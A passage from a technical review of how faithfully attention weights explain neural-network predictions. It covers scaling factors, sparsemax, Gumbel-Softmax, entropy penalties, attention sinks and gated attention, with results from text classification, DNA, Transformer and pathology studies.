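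In a further experiment, they added a penalty to the training objective to keep $w\cdot\theta$, the overlap between the attention and output vectors, small. Positive and negative words then generally scored above neutral ones even with a large scaling factor, though test accuracy did not improve significantly. Flat weights can therefore occur with a sensible ranking. The ranking was poor at a factor of 100 because the large factor allowed the overlap to dominate.

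With an LSTM encoder, accuracy barely depends on the factor, even at 0.001, which makes the weights too sharp from the start for training to correct them. The classifier can presumably still do well when nearly all the weight falls on an arbitrary word, because each LSTM state carries context. Without an encoder, the classifier gets little besides that word, and accuracy falls almost to the level of guessing.

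### Additive attention at the same scale

Sun and Lu also trained an additive scorer on SST with its scores divided by 10. They describe its polarity and attention scores as similar to those of the dot product. This similarity is hard to reconcile with additive attention's clear advantage in the removal tests and its much higher correlations in the study by Wen and colleagues.

The scaling factor could account for part of the disagreement. Chrysostomou and Aletras in effect used a factor of 1 for additive attention and $\sqrt{N}$ for the dot product, where $N$ is the size of the hidden representation. By Sun and Lu's analysis, the larger factor increases the influence of the side effect that drives positive and negative words apart. The factor would be about 28 for the standard smaller version of BERT, whose representations have 768 components. BERT is also where most of the gap remained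 after Chrysostomou and Aletras weakened the influence of context. This suggests that the scaling factor plays a part, but BERT also mixes in a great deal of context, which could have the same effect.

A difference in scaling factors can't explain Wen and colleagues' text classification results, because neither scoring function had one. However, equal factors don't guarantee equally sharp weights, because a tanh layer and a plain inner product produce scores of different sizes. Sun and Lu's plots suggest this difference. With a scaling factor of 10, the additive scores on SST ranged from roughly −2 to 4, and the dot-product scores from roughly −1.5 to 2. The largest possible ratio between two weights is then about 400 for the additive scorer and 33 for the dot product.

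The studies also measure different things. Sun and Lu plotted thousands of words from the whole vocabulary, and two such plots can look alike even if the models rank different words first in many individual texts. A removal test depends on those top words. Sun and Lu's comparison also covers only one dataset, does not measure how similar the plots are, and uses weight regularisation for the additive model but not for the dot product.

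The absence of an encoder may matter most. Without one, training can adjust each word's embedding freely to suit either scorer, and no word's representation contains information about its neighbours. This fits what Chrysostomou and Aletras found. When they reduced the influence of context and ranked words by weight times gradient, the gap between the scoring functions nearly closed for most encoders. The functions may behave alike on separate word embeddings and differ mainly on representations that mix words together. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by adding encoders one at a time while keeping the scale fixed.

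### Flat weights and Gumbel-Softmax

Wen and colleagues found that their low-correlation models tended to have flatter weights, and concluded that attention weights are unreliable indicators when their values are close together. They tested this by replacing softmax with Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 0.8.

Gumbel-Softmax adds an independent random number $g_t$ to each score before dividing by the temperature:

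$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp((e_t + g_t)/T)}{\sum_k \exp((e_k + g_k)/T)}$$

The lower temperature widens all gaps between scores by a quarter. In the film review "a dull dated film", with scores of 0, 2, 1 and 0, this alone would raise the weight of "dull" from 0.61 to 0.69. The noise has a larger effect. Its standard deviation is about 1.3, so "dated" would outrank "dull" in about 27% of random draws, even though its score is one point lower.

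The correlation rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 models, one for each combination of encoder, scoring function and dataset:

| Task | Additive | Deep | Dot product | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 20 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 | 59 of 63 |
| Question answering | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 27 |
| Natural language inference | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 31 of 33 | 28 of 33 | 26 of 33 | 85 of 99 |

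The published table lists the dot product's total as 25, but its entries add up to 26, which is also the number needed to reach 85.

That is far more than half, so the change evidently had an effect. The size of the effect is unclear because Wen and colleagues don't report how large the increases were and count unchanged correlations as successes. They explain that the unchanged models already had correlations near 1. Such models had little room to improve, which could be why additive attention, with the highest correlations to begin with, has the best record in the table.

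The intervention also changed more than sharpness. Noise during training favors wide gaps between the scores of useful and useless tokens, because random numbers are then less likely to swap them. This might improve the ranking itself. But sharper weights can raise this correlation even when the ranking is no better. The experiment therefore supports a link between sharpness and the correlation, but it can't show that sharper weights make a heatmap more faithful. Testing the temperature without noise, and the noise with a temperature of 1, would at least have shown which part was responsible.

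### Sparse attention and the words behind it

If flat weights are the problem, the natural remedy is sparse attention, which sets many weights to exactly zero, as softmax never does. Sparsemax, the best-known alternative, instead finds the set of weights closest to the scores:

$$\text{sparsemax}(e) = \arg\min_{\alpha}\; \|\alpha - e\|^2,$$

where the weights must be at least zero and sum to one. For the film review's scores it gives "dull" a weight of 1 and the other words nothing. If all the scores were half as large, "dull" would get 0.75, "dated" 0.25 and the rest still nothing, so the scale of the scores matters here too.

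Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, trained text classifiers with softmax and sparsemax. Some combined a BiLSTM with additive attention and others a small Transformer encoder with dot-product attention. They then calculated the Kendall correlation between the attention weights and the size of the output's gradient, once for the input words and once for the hidden representations:

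| Model and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Representations, softmax | Representations, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, film reviews | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, film reviews | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

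Sparsity raises the agreement with hidden representations in five of the six rows, to nearly 1 for the BiLSTM. Part of this increase is automatic, because a representation with zero weight drops out of the average, so it has no influence on the output and both measures rank it last. Agreement with the input words falls in four rows, rises clearly in one and hardly changes in the other. When Meister and colleagues gradually increased sparsity on the film reviews, agreement with the input words declined.

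This matters for the Gumbel-Softmax result because Wen and colleagues measured only the link between weights and hidden representations. Sharper weights can strengthen that link without making the words behind those representations easier to identify. Meister and colleagues also measured how many words influence each hidden representation. In the BiLSTM for film reviews, the entropy of this influence was 72% of its maximum under sparsemax and 71% under softmax. For a review of average length (179 tokens), 72% is equivalent to about 42 words having equal influence. Even if a heatmap for such a model highlights a single position, the hidden representation there mixes information from dozens of words.

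They suggest that agreement falls because sparse attention may encourage the encoder to mix in more context. The evidence for this is weak. More mixing would spread out the influence on each representation, but in five of six comparisons that influence was slightly more concentrated under sparsemax. Most of the differences were within one standard deviation, however.

They also write that the importance of input words becomes more dispersed as attention becomes sparser, but the correlations they report imply that it becomes more concentrated. The correlations between their sparsity setting (higher is sparser) and the entropy of word importance are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. Either the description or the sign must be wrong, so this result is best left aside.

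There is still good reason to doubt sparse heatmaps of contextual encoders, although Meister and colleagues note a 2020 finding by Treviso and Martins that sparsity improved a different measure of explanation quality.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes existing language models so that as few pairs of tokens as possible exchange information. Each pair gets a gate that is open with probability $\sigma(q^\top k)$, where $\sigma$ maps the product to a value between 0 and 1. A closed gate removes the pair's softmax weight. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss within a set limit. In GPT-2, 0.22% of the connections stayed open, and the loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 0.44% stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

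Draye and colleagues saw the benefit when they looked for the parts of the network behind a given behaviour, such as copying a letter. They replaced the activity of individual components and checked whether the prediction changed. In the sparse models, up to four times fewer attention heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. This is compatible with Meister's results, since a smaller set of connections is easier to examine even if each one carries information about many words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation.

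### Sharpness when the right answer is known

Text classification datasets don't record which word should get the most weight. Pandey and colleagues avoided this problem with their sets of nine photographs, of which exactly one determined the label. They tried several ways to make the weights sharper, including an entropy penalty, which adds a multiple of the entropy of the weights to the training loss. They also tried hard attention, which uses only one photograph at a time, and spherical softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the square of the score. The results are averages over three runs:

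| Method | Accuracy | Relevant photograph ranked first | Entropy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 1.03 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 0.81 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 0.49 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 1.06 |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 0.07 |

The entropy penalty made the weights sharper without improving the ranking, while spherical softmax improved the ranking by 11 points with weights as flat as ordinary softmax's. So in this experiment, sharper weights were neither sufficient nor necessary for a better ranking. Accuracy was almost the same in all the versions except hard attention. Spherical softmax may have helped because squaring gives large weights to strongly negative scores as well as strongly positive ones, so the scorer doesn't have to put every relevant photograph at the same end of the scale.

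Sparsemax's advantage also depended on the setup. When the layer averaged hidden representations instead of the photographs, sparsemax ranked the relevant photograph first in 85.5% of cases, compared with 86.2% for softmax. On simple artificial data consisting of points in a plane, softmax, the entropy penalty and sparsemax were within a percentage point of each other.

An entropy penalty did help in a recent study of DNA. In *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026) tried to find pairs of transcription factors that work together. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on and off, and each binds to a characteristic short pattern in the DNA. The weights of a scaled dot-product layer may show which patterns the model relates to each other.

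The test used artificial DNA sequences in which the interacting pairs of patterns were known. Each dataset had 40, 60 or 80 such pairs and 60,000 sequences, each 300 letters long. A positive sequence contained three of the pairs, with the two patterns of a pair 8 to 15 letters apart. A negative sequence contained one to three single patterns at least 40 letters apart. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart, and a statistical procedure then extracted pairs from its attention weights.

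With the entropy penalty, the procedure reported fewer false pairs and, in most cases, found more of the true ones. Jabeen and Ben-Hur show these gains only in charts. Classification accuracy stayed about the same. In a separate test on the dataset with 60 pairs, the basic model's recovered pairs had an F1 of 0.33, so the extracted list was far from complete and correct.

On real DNA, the penalty lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.79 for the basic model of human gene promoters and from 0.84 to 0.81 for a deeper model. On DNA from the plant *Arabidopsis*, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.77 for the basic model and from 0.83 to 0.82 for the deeper one. The penalty increased the number of pairs found in the human data, but some models found more pairs in the *Arabidopsis* data without it. Jabeen and Ben-Hur suggest that the much larger plant dataset made real interactions easier to detect in noisy weights.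 These counts are weak evidence of correctness, because the true pairs in real DNA are mostly unknown.

Jabeen and Ben-Hur's success need not conflict with Pandey's failure with the same kind of penalty. The DNA procedure keeps only above-average weights and compares them with weights from negative sequences, so it works better when small, irrelevant weights shrink towards zero. Pandey's measure depends only on which item comes first, and sharpening alone doesn't change that. Another difference is that Jabeen and Ben-Hur chose the strength of the penalty by how well it recovered known pairs in a separate artificial dataset, and someone with only real data couldn't tune it that way.

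### What a matched comparison would need

None of these experiments varies the scoring function while holding sharpness fixed. Sun and Lu matched the scaling factor but not the entropy. Wen and colleagues changed the sharpness of every model but didn't equalize it across models, and Meister's additive and dot-product models had different encoders.

A matched comparison would train additive, deep and dot-product scorers with the same encoder, output layer and optimiser, and from the same starting values where possible. It would tune the scaling factor separately for each function instead of fixing it at 1 for one function and $\sqrt{d}$ for another. The models would also have to reach the same accuracy, because otherwise a badly trained scorer could be mistaken for an unreadable one.

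Entropy is harder to match. The simplest way is to adjust each trained model's temperature until all the models have the same effective number of tokens. This is useful for measures that depend on the sizes of the weights, such as Wen's weighted correlation, but it can't explain a difference in which token gets the largest weight.

To find out whether sharpness during training affects the order, the models must have matching entropy while they learn. One could add a penalty for departing from a target entropy $H^*$:

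$$\text{loss} + \mu\,(H - H^*)^2$$

Running the experiment with several targets, from nearly flat to nearly one-hot, would show how each function's ranking changes with sharpness. The results should also include the largest weight.

Forcing weights to be sharp can make a model less accurate, and the scorers would then no longer be matched in accuracy. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) reports this in models that classify brain recordings. At a temperature of 0.001, normalised entropy fell to between 0.03 and 0.29 in six settings, but average performance was 2.6 to 23.7 points worse than with uniform weights. The comparison would have to use only entropies at which all the scorers remain accurate.

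The comparison needs data with a known ground truth. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* uses a single attention head to find the largest item in a set, partly because this allows a direct comparison of the weights with the true sizes. Pandey's photographs and the implanted DNA patterns also provide a known answer to check the weights against. It would help to have two tasks, one where the relevant items all lie in one direction and one where they lie in opposite directions, like praise and criticism. If additive attention did better only on the second task, the likely cause would be the kinds of ranking it can express. If it did better on both at equal entropy, that would suggest the cause is how it learns.

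Knowing the task's answer doesn't guarantee that the model used the relevant item in the expected way. In one of Pandey's artificial examples, the output layer was a small nonlinear network that learned to predict the label from an almost even average of the items before the scorer had learned to favor the relevant one. The final model was accurate but often gave more weight to an irrelevant item. The experiment should therefore use a linear output layer and a task that a model with equal weights can't solve. It should also replace the planted item in each input and check that the prediction changes.

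Tests of attention scores need to be checked with signals planted in the data. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* does this for models of gene activity. Adding attention-derived scores to simple gene properties did not improve predictions of which genes respond when researchers disrupt another gene. The same tests detected a planted relationship between genes, so the negative result wasn't due to an insensitive method.

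Finally, each condition needs many training runs. Haab and colleagues found so much variation between runs that comparing three runs per scoring function could easily favour the wrong one.

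## Do these findings hold for the attention inside today's Transformers?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far have a single attention layer, and the output layer receives only that layer's weighted average. In a Transformer, many heads in many layers each add to representations that already mix information from many tokens. Every head uses the same softmax, so the limits on score range and the effect of text length carry over. It is much less clear whether additive weights would also be easier to read than dot-product weights. DiGiugno and Mahmood put a feed-forward score into one layer of a small language model but didn't examine its weights, and no one appears to have tested whether additive scores make a full Transformer's heatmaps more faithful.

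### One heatmap among many

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe the design of Llama, a family of open-weight language models that many later models resemble. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. If $H$ holds the hidden representations of all tokens and $F$ is one of these blocks, the block performs the update

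$$H_{\text{new}} = H + F(\text{norm}(H)).$$

A Transformer block adds its output to its input through a residual connection, which changes what a small attention weight means. A hidden representation with zero weight drops out of a pooling classifier's prediction, but in a Transformer it drops out of only one head's update at one position. The residual connection still carries the representation to the next block, where other heads can use it.

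Transformers also produce far more attention weights to inspect. The standard smaller version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of 128 tokens produces 144 tables of 128 × 128 weights, or about 2.4 million weights. Each row of a table has its own query, so the limits of a pooling scorer with one fixed direction don't apply directly. However, the mixing of context gets worse with every layer. In tests by Chrysostomou and Aletras, deleting the most attended word changed fewer predictions with BERT than with any other encoder.

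### A large weight on a small vector

A Transformer head doesn't average the representations that it scores. It first multiplies each one by a value matrix and an output matrix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O.$$

A token's contribution is the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, so it depends on the length of $f(x_j)$ as much as on the weight. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose transformed vectors have two components each:

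| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Contribution | Norm of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) | 0.20 |

A heatmap would show A as nine times more important than B, but B contributes more than twice as much to the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Many heads put large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage and has no content of its own. For separators, weight and vector norm had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave separators more weight tended to give them shorter vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but its weights hardly depended on word frequency.

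They then trained a Transformer to translate German into English and tried to recover which German word matched each English one. Taking the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer, and taking the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0%. Two older programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. One could also find the best layer without knowing the correct alignments, because it had the largest contributions on average.

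The layer also determines which English word the weights refer to. In one example, when the model had just produced "a" and was about to produce "student", early layers attended to "ein" (German for "a") and later layers attended to "Schüler" ("student"). The error rate of 29.8% comes from matching the weights to the word just produced. Matching them to the next word, as Bahdanau and colleagues did in their plots, raised the best layer's error to 47.7%.

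The norm corrects a heatmap for one missing factor, but it ignores direction. Two contributions with large norms can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may not use what a head adds. Norms therefore measure how much each token adds to a head's output, not how much the model's prediction depends on that token.

### Why heads attend to the first token

The separator in BERT is an example of an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that gets an exceptionally large weight but carries little information. In language models it is usually the first token, often a marker that begins every text. In image models it can be a patch of background. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a language model with 15 billion parameters,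 46.7% of all attention went to the first token, and in one layer 83% did.

The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one. A head with nothing useful to add at a position must still put its weight somewhere, and putting it on a token with a very short value vector barely changes the output. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem about a simple task. Each sequence begins with a fixed start token and contains one trigger token at a random position, and the other tokens have random content. The attention layer must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, at the trigger and zero everywhere else.

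If the layer gave ordinary tokens a noticeable weight at the positions where it should output zero, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, and the layer could not reproduce their average at the trigger. The start token never changes and isn't part of the average, so its value vector can be zero without affecting that average. As the error of a single-layer model approaches zero, the weight on the start token must therefore approach 1 at every position except the trigger. For deeper models, the guarantee is weaker and covers at least one layer and one position. Attention that replaces softmax with ReLU can set all its weights to zero, and Ran-Milo proved that it can solve the task without a sink.

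According to Ran-Milo, the argument extends to any attention whose weights sum to more than some fixed positive number and don't increase when another key is added. Softmax has both properties whichever formula produces the scores, so additive and deep attention would also need a sink for this task.

Some heads in real models behave like the solution to this task. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, and one in Llama 2 that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

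This probably isn't the only reason for sinks. Sun and colleagues report suppressing sinks without making language modelling worse, and they attribute sinks mainly to head dimension and the lengths of the training texts. The theorem requires outputs very close to zero, but a language model may work well despite small unwanted updates. The training objective also seems to matter. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, removed nearly all of the sink by changing only the objective, but their models were small, with about a million parameters.

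### Sharp weights that say little about the text

Sun and colleagues traced how a sink forms in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write extremely large values into a few components of the token's representation. The normalisation step before each later block divides by the vector's length, which these few components almost entirely determine. The result is nearly the same vector whatever the text is, so the key that attracts so much weight is almost constant for a given model.

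A sink can also make measures of sharpness misleading. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.83 and divides the rest equally among 1,000 other tokens. The effective number of tokens is about 5, as if the head had picked out a few relevant ones. If we leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights, the effective number is 1,000, because the head weights all those tokens equally. Comparisons of entropy between large language models, such as between models with and without QK-Norm, are hard to interpret unless they treat sinks separately.

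A sink can sometimes do more than absorb the weight that an idle head has to put somewhere. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They found two kinds of sink that look the same in a heatmap. One kind has a value vector less than a fifth as long as usual, so attending to it adds almost nothing. The other has a value vector of ordinary length, which the head adds to many patches at once, an effect they call broadcasting.

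They confirmed the difference by setting the value vector to zero, which hardly affected the final representations for the first kind but changed them substantially for the second. Replacing a broadcasting sink's vector with that of a sink from another image had much less effect than replacing it with the vector of an ordinary patch, so even the broadcast seems to be largely the same across images.

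### Gates and learned sink terms

If sinks arise because a head can't output nothing, one remedy is to let it do so. Qiu and colleagues multiply the head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the hidden representation at the current position. In the most effective version, each component of each head's output has its own gate. They compared several designs in a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens:

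| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per component of each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Learned but the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The designs that nearly remove the sink can switch each head off at one position and leave it on at another. A gate on the value vectors can't do this, because its setting depends on the token that receives attention and so is the same for every query. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can't switch a head off, and the sink hardly shrinks.

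A heatmap may look more informative when the first token gets less weight, but it now leaves out the gate. In the best design the average gate value was 0.116, so most of what the heads computed never reached the next layer. A word could have a weight of 0.9 and still contribute little if the head's gates are nearly closed. Measuring its contribution would require the gate as well as the weight and the value vector.

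Another remedy changes softmax itself. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces it to a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant to the denominator, so that the weights can sum to less than one. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use a learned number $b$ for each head:

$$\tilde\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\exp(b) + \sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* proves that this is the same as multiplying every ordinary softmax weight by the same factor, $\sigma(\ln\sum_k \exp(e_k) - b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. For the film review "a dull dated film", with scores of 0, 2, 1 and 0 and $b = 4$, the factor is 0.18. The weight of "dull" drops from 0.61 to 0.11, and the four weights sum to 0.18 instead of 1. The ranking doesn't change, and a heatmap that rescales the weights to fill its colour range would look identical, although the head contributes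 less than a fifth as much.

GPT-OSS still has sinks on the first token, mainly in its middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that this is because the learned term has no value vector, so a head can add a constant vector only by taking it from a real token. The sinks come and go from layer to layer because some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) points out that the weight on the first token must be zero in such a layer once that token is outside the window. A missing sink in that case is therefore not evidence about the state of the model.

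Other recent models have replaced many of their softmax layers. Yang and Song counted a sink as present when at least half of a layer's heads gave the first token more than 30% of their weight on average. With texts of 256 tokens, Qwen3 had a sink in 499 of 500 texts. Qwen3.6, which uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, had one in 27 of 50, and the sink persisted at the next full-attention layer in only 5 of those 27. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

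According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use linear attention, which stores the text in a memory of fixed size, and the other 24 use gated attention. The linear layers never compute softmax weights over the tokens, so about three quarters of the layers have no attention weights to inspect.

Removing one kind of sink can also increase the number of another kind. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to a vision Transformer, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. They reduced broadcasting sinks to 0.53 by adding a separate path for information that all patches share and a penalty for sending it through attention.

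### Does a language model need the dot product?

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) tested which parts of the standard attention design language models need in *Deconstructing Attention*. All versions of their model had the same number of parameters, about 500 million. They applied each change either to every layer or to every second layer, with standard attention in the other layers.

The "Taylor" version below replaces the exponential in softmax with a simple polynomial. The "own query and key" version scores each token by multiplying its query by its key. In the last three versions, the queries and keys come from random vectors, from one unrelated text, or from the input's word embeddings instead of its current hidden representations. Accuracy is the average over seven language-understanding tasks, where guessing would give 39.9%.

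| Attention | Perplexity, all layers changed | Accuracy, all layers | Perplexity, half changed | Accuracy, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (no change) | 38.1 | 51.9% | | |
| No exchange between tokens | 993.5 | 40.0% | 45.8 | 48.7% |
| Taylor | 47.9 | 50.2% | 39.4 | 51.6% |
| Own query and key | about 90,000 | 39.3% | 39.4 | 52.9% |
| Random vectors | 84.8 | 48.0% | 39.3 | 49.8% |
| One unrelated text | 79.1 | 50.0% | 38.5 | 52.6% |
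| Word embeddings | 79.9 | 49.4% | 38.7 | 51.8% |

When Xue and colleagues changed every layer, all the changes made the model worse. The average accuracy understates the damage. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the standard model was right 22.9% of the time and the Taylor version 18.5%. The versions with random vectors or an unrelated text were right less than 1.5% of the time. When half the layers kept standard attention, most of the losses nearly disappeared, although removing all exchange between tokens still raised perplexity to 45.8.

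The version that scores each token using its own query and key is the closest to attention pooling, because a token's score is the same for every position that attends to it. Brody and colleagues call this kind of attention static. This version failed completely when used in every layer but did as well as the standard model when used in half of them. The fixed ranking may not be the only reason it failed, because the scores in some of the last layers exceeded 1,000, which saturates softmax and makes training difficult. With standard layers in between, the scores stayed below 10.

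These results also show that a model's performance is a poor guide to what its heatmaps can explain. In the version with random vectors, the weights in half the layers were the same for every text of a given length, so they can't explain why the model treated one text differently from another. Yet perplexity was only 1.2 points higher than in the standard model. Sharpness also depended on the neighbouring layers. Near the top of the network, weights were highly concentrated in the standard model but more spread out, with a smaller sink, in the model that alternated standard layers with random-vector ones.

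Xue and colleagues' results suggest that a language model could tolerate a different scoring function, particularly in some of its layers. The results don't suggest that a different function would make the weights easier to read, and the study didn't test additive or deep scores.

### Attention patterns as evidence in current research

Recent interpretability research often starts from an attention pattern and then checks it by changing something inside the model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) combines such interventions with an analysis of the model's parameters and traces the sink to three parts: a learned offset in the queries, the first feed-forward block's effect on the encoding of a token's position, and the structure of the key matrix. Models that lack any one of these parts still develop sinks, so the same pattern can have different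 causes in different models.

Fesser and colleagues used a similar method on vision models. They located the sinks with the heatmap, used the length of the value vectors and the structure of the head's output to form a hypothesis about what each sink was doing, and tested it by replacing the vectors. The heatmap alone would not have distinguished the two kinds of sink.

Yang and Song altered the hidden representations after a layer had computed its attention weights, then measured the attention sink in later layers. They compared the results with those of random alterations of equal size, to check whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect. The chosen alteration weakened the sink in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened it in GPT-OSS, where the effect had the same sign in all 30 texts.

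Yang and Song also asked how the attention sink had weakened in Qwen2.5. The change in the first token's weight had the same sign as the change in its lead over the next-best token in 97.7% of cases, but the same sign as the change in its value vector's length in only 33.9%. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because they calculated the lead from the attention weights themselves, so the weight and the lead could rarely have moved in opposite directions.

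Other researchers try to simplify the patterns before reading them. A head can take part in several unrelated operations, and one operation can be spread over several heads, so *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* replaces the heads with a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. It reports cleaner versions of known patterns, such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. It also reports units that do this with characters inside a token, which a table of weights between whole tokens wouldn't show. Sparse fine-tuning by Draye and colleagues has a similar aim but changes the model itself.

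### Pooling is still in use

Attention pooling is still used alongside Transformers and even inside them. In their vision model, Fesser and colleagues added a separate path that uses attention pooling with a linear score to condense the patches into one vector.

Additive pooling remains common in pathology, where a digital image of a tissue slide is too large for a network to process at once. Software cuts the slide into thousands of tiles, an encoder turns each tile into a vector, and attention combines the vectors for a single diagnosis. The weights, displayed over the slide, then suggest which regions to inspect. A common version multiplies each tanh unit by a sigmoid gate:

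$$e_j = v^\top \left[\tanh(W h_j) \odot \sigma(U h_j)\right]$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors component by component. A tanh scorer without offsets can't rank two opposite representations both above a neutral one, but the gate removes this limit. For a single number $x$, two gated units can form $\tanh(x)\,[\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x)]$, which is zero at $x = 0$ and about 0.90 at both $x = 3$ and $x = -3$.

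If the encoder processes each tile separately, each weight refers to a single tile, and one can work out exactly what removing that tile does. The other scores don't change, so softmax simply rescales the remaining weights, and the average $c$ shifts by

$$c_{\text{new}} - c = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(c - h_j).$$

The effect of removing a tile depends on its weight and on how much its representation differs from the weighted average $c$. If a tumour fills most of a slide, a typical tumour tile may have a large weight and a representation close to $c$, so removing it changes almost nothing. Removing an unusual tile with a smaller weight could have a larger effect.

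Haab and colleagues tested additive pooling models that are close to this setting. Even on the models' best task, a relevant item outranked an irrelevant one only 84% of the time. At that rate, a heatmap of a slide with 10,000 irrelevant tiles would, on average, rank about 1,600 of them above a relevant tile. Real slides may be easier or harder than the artificial datasets used in those tests.
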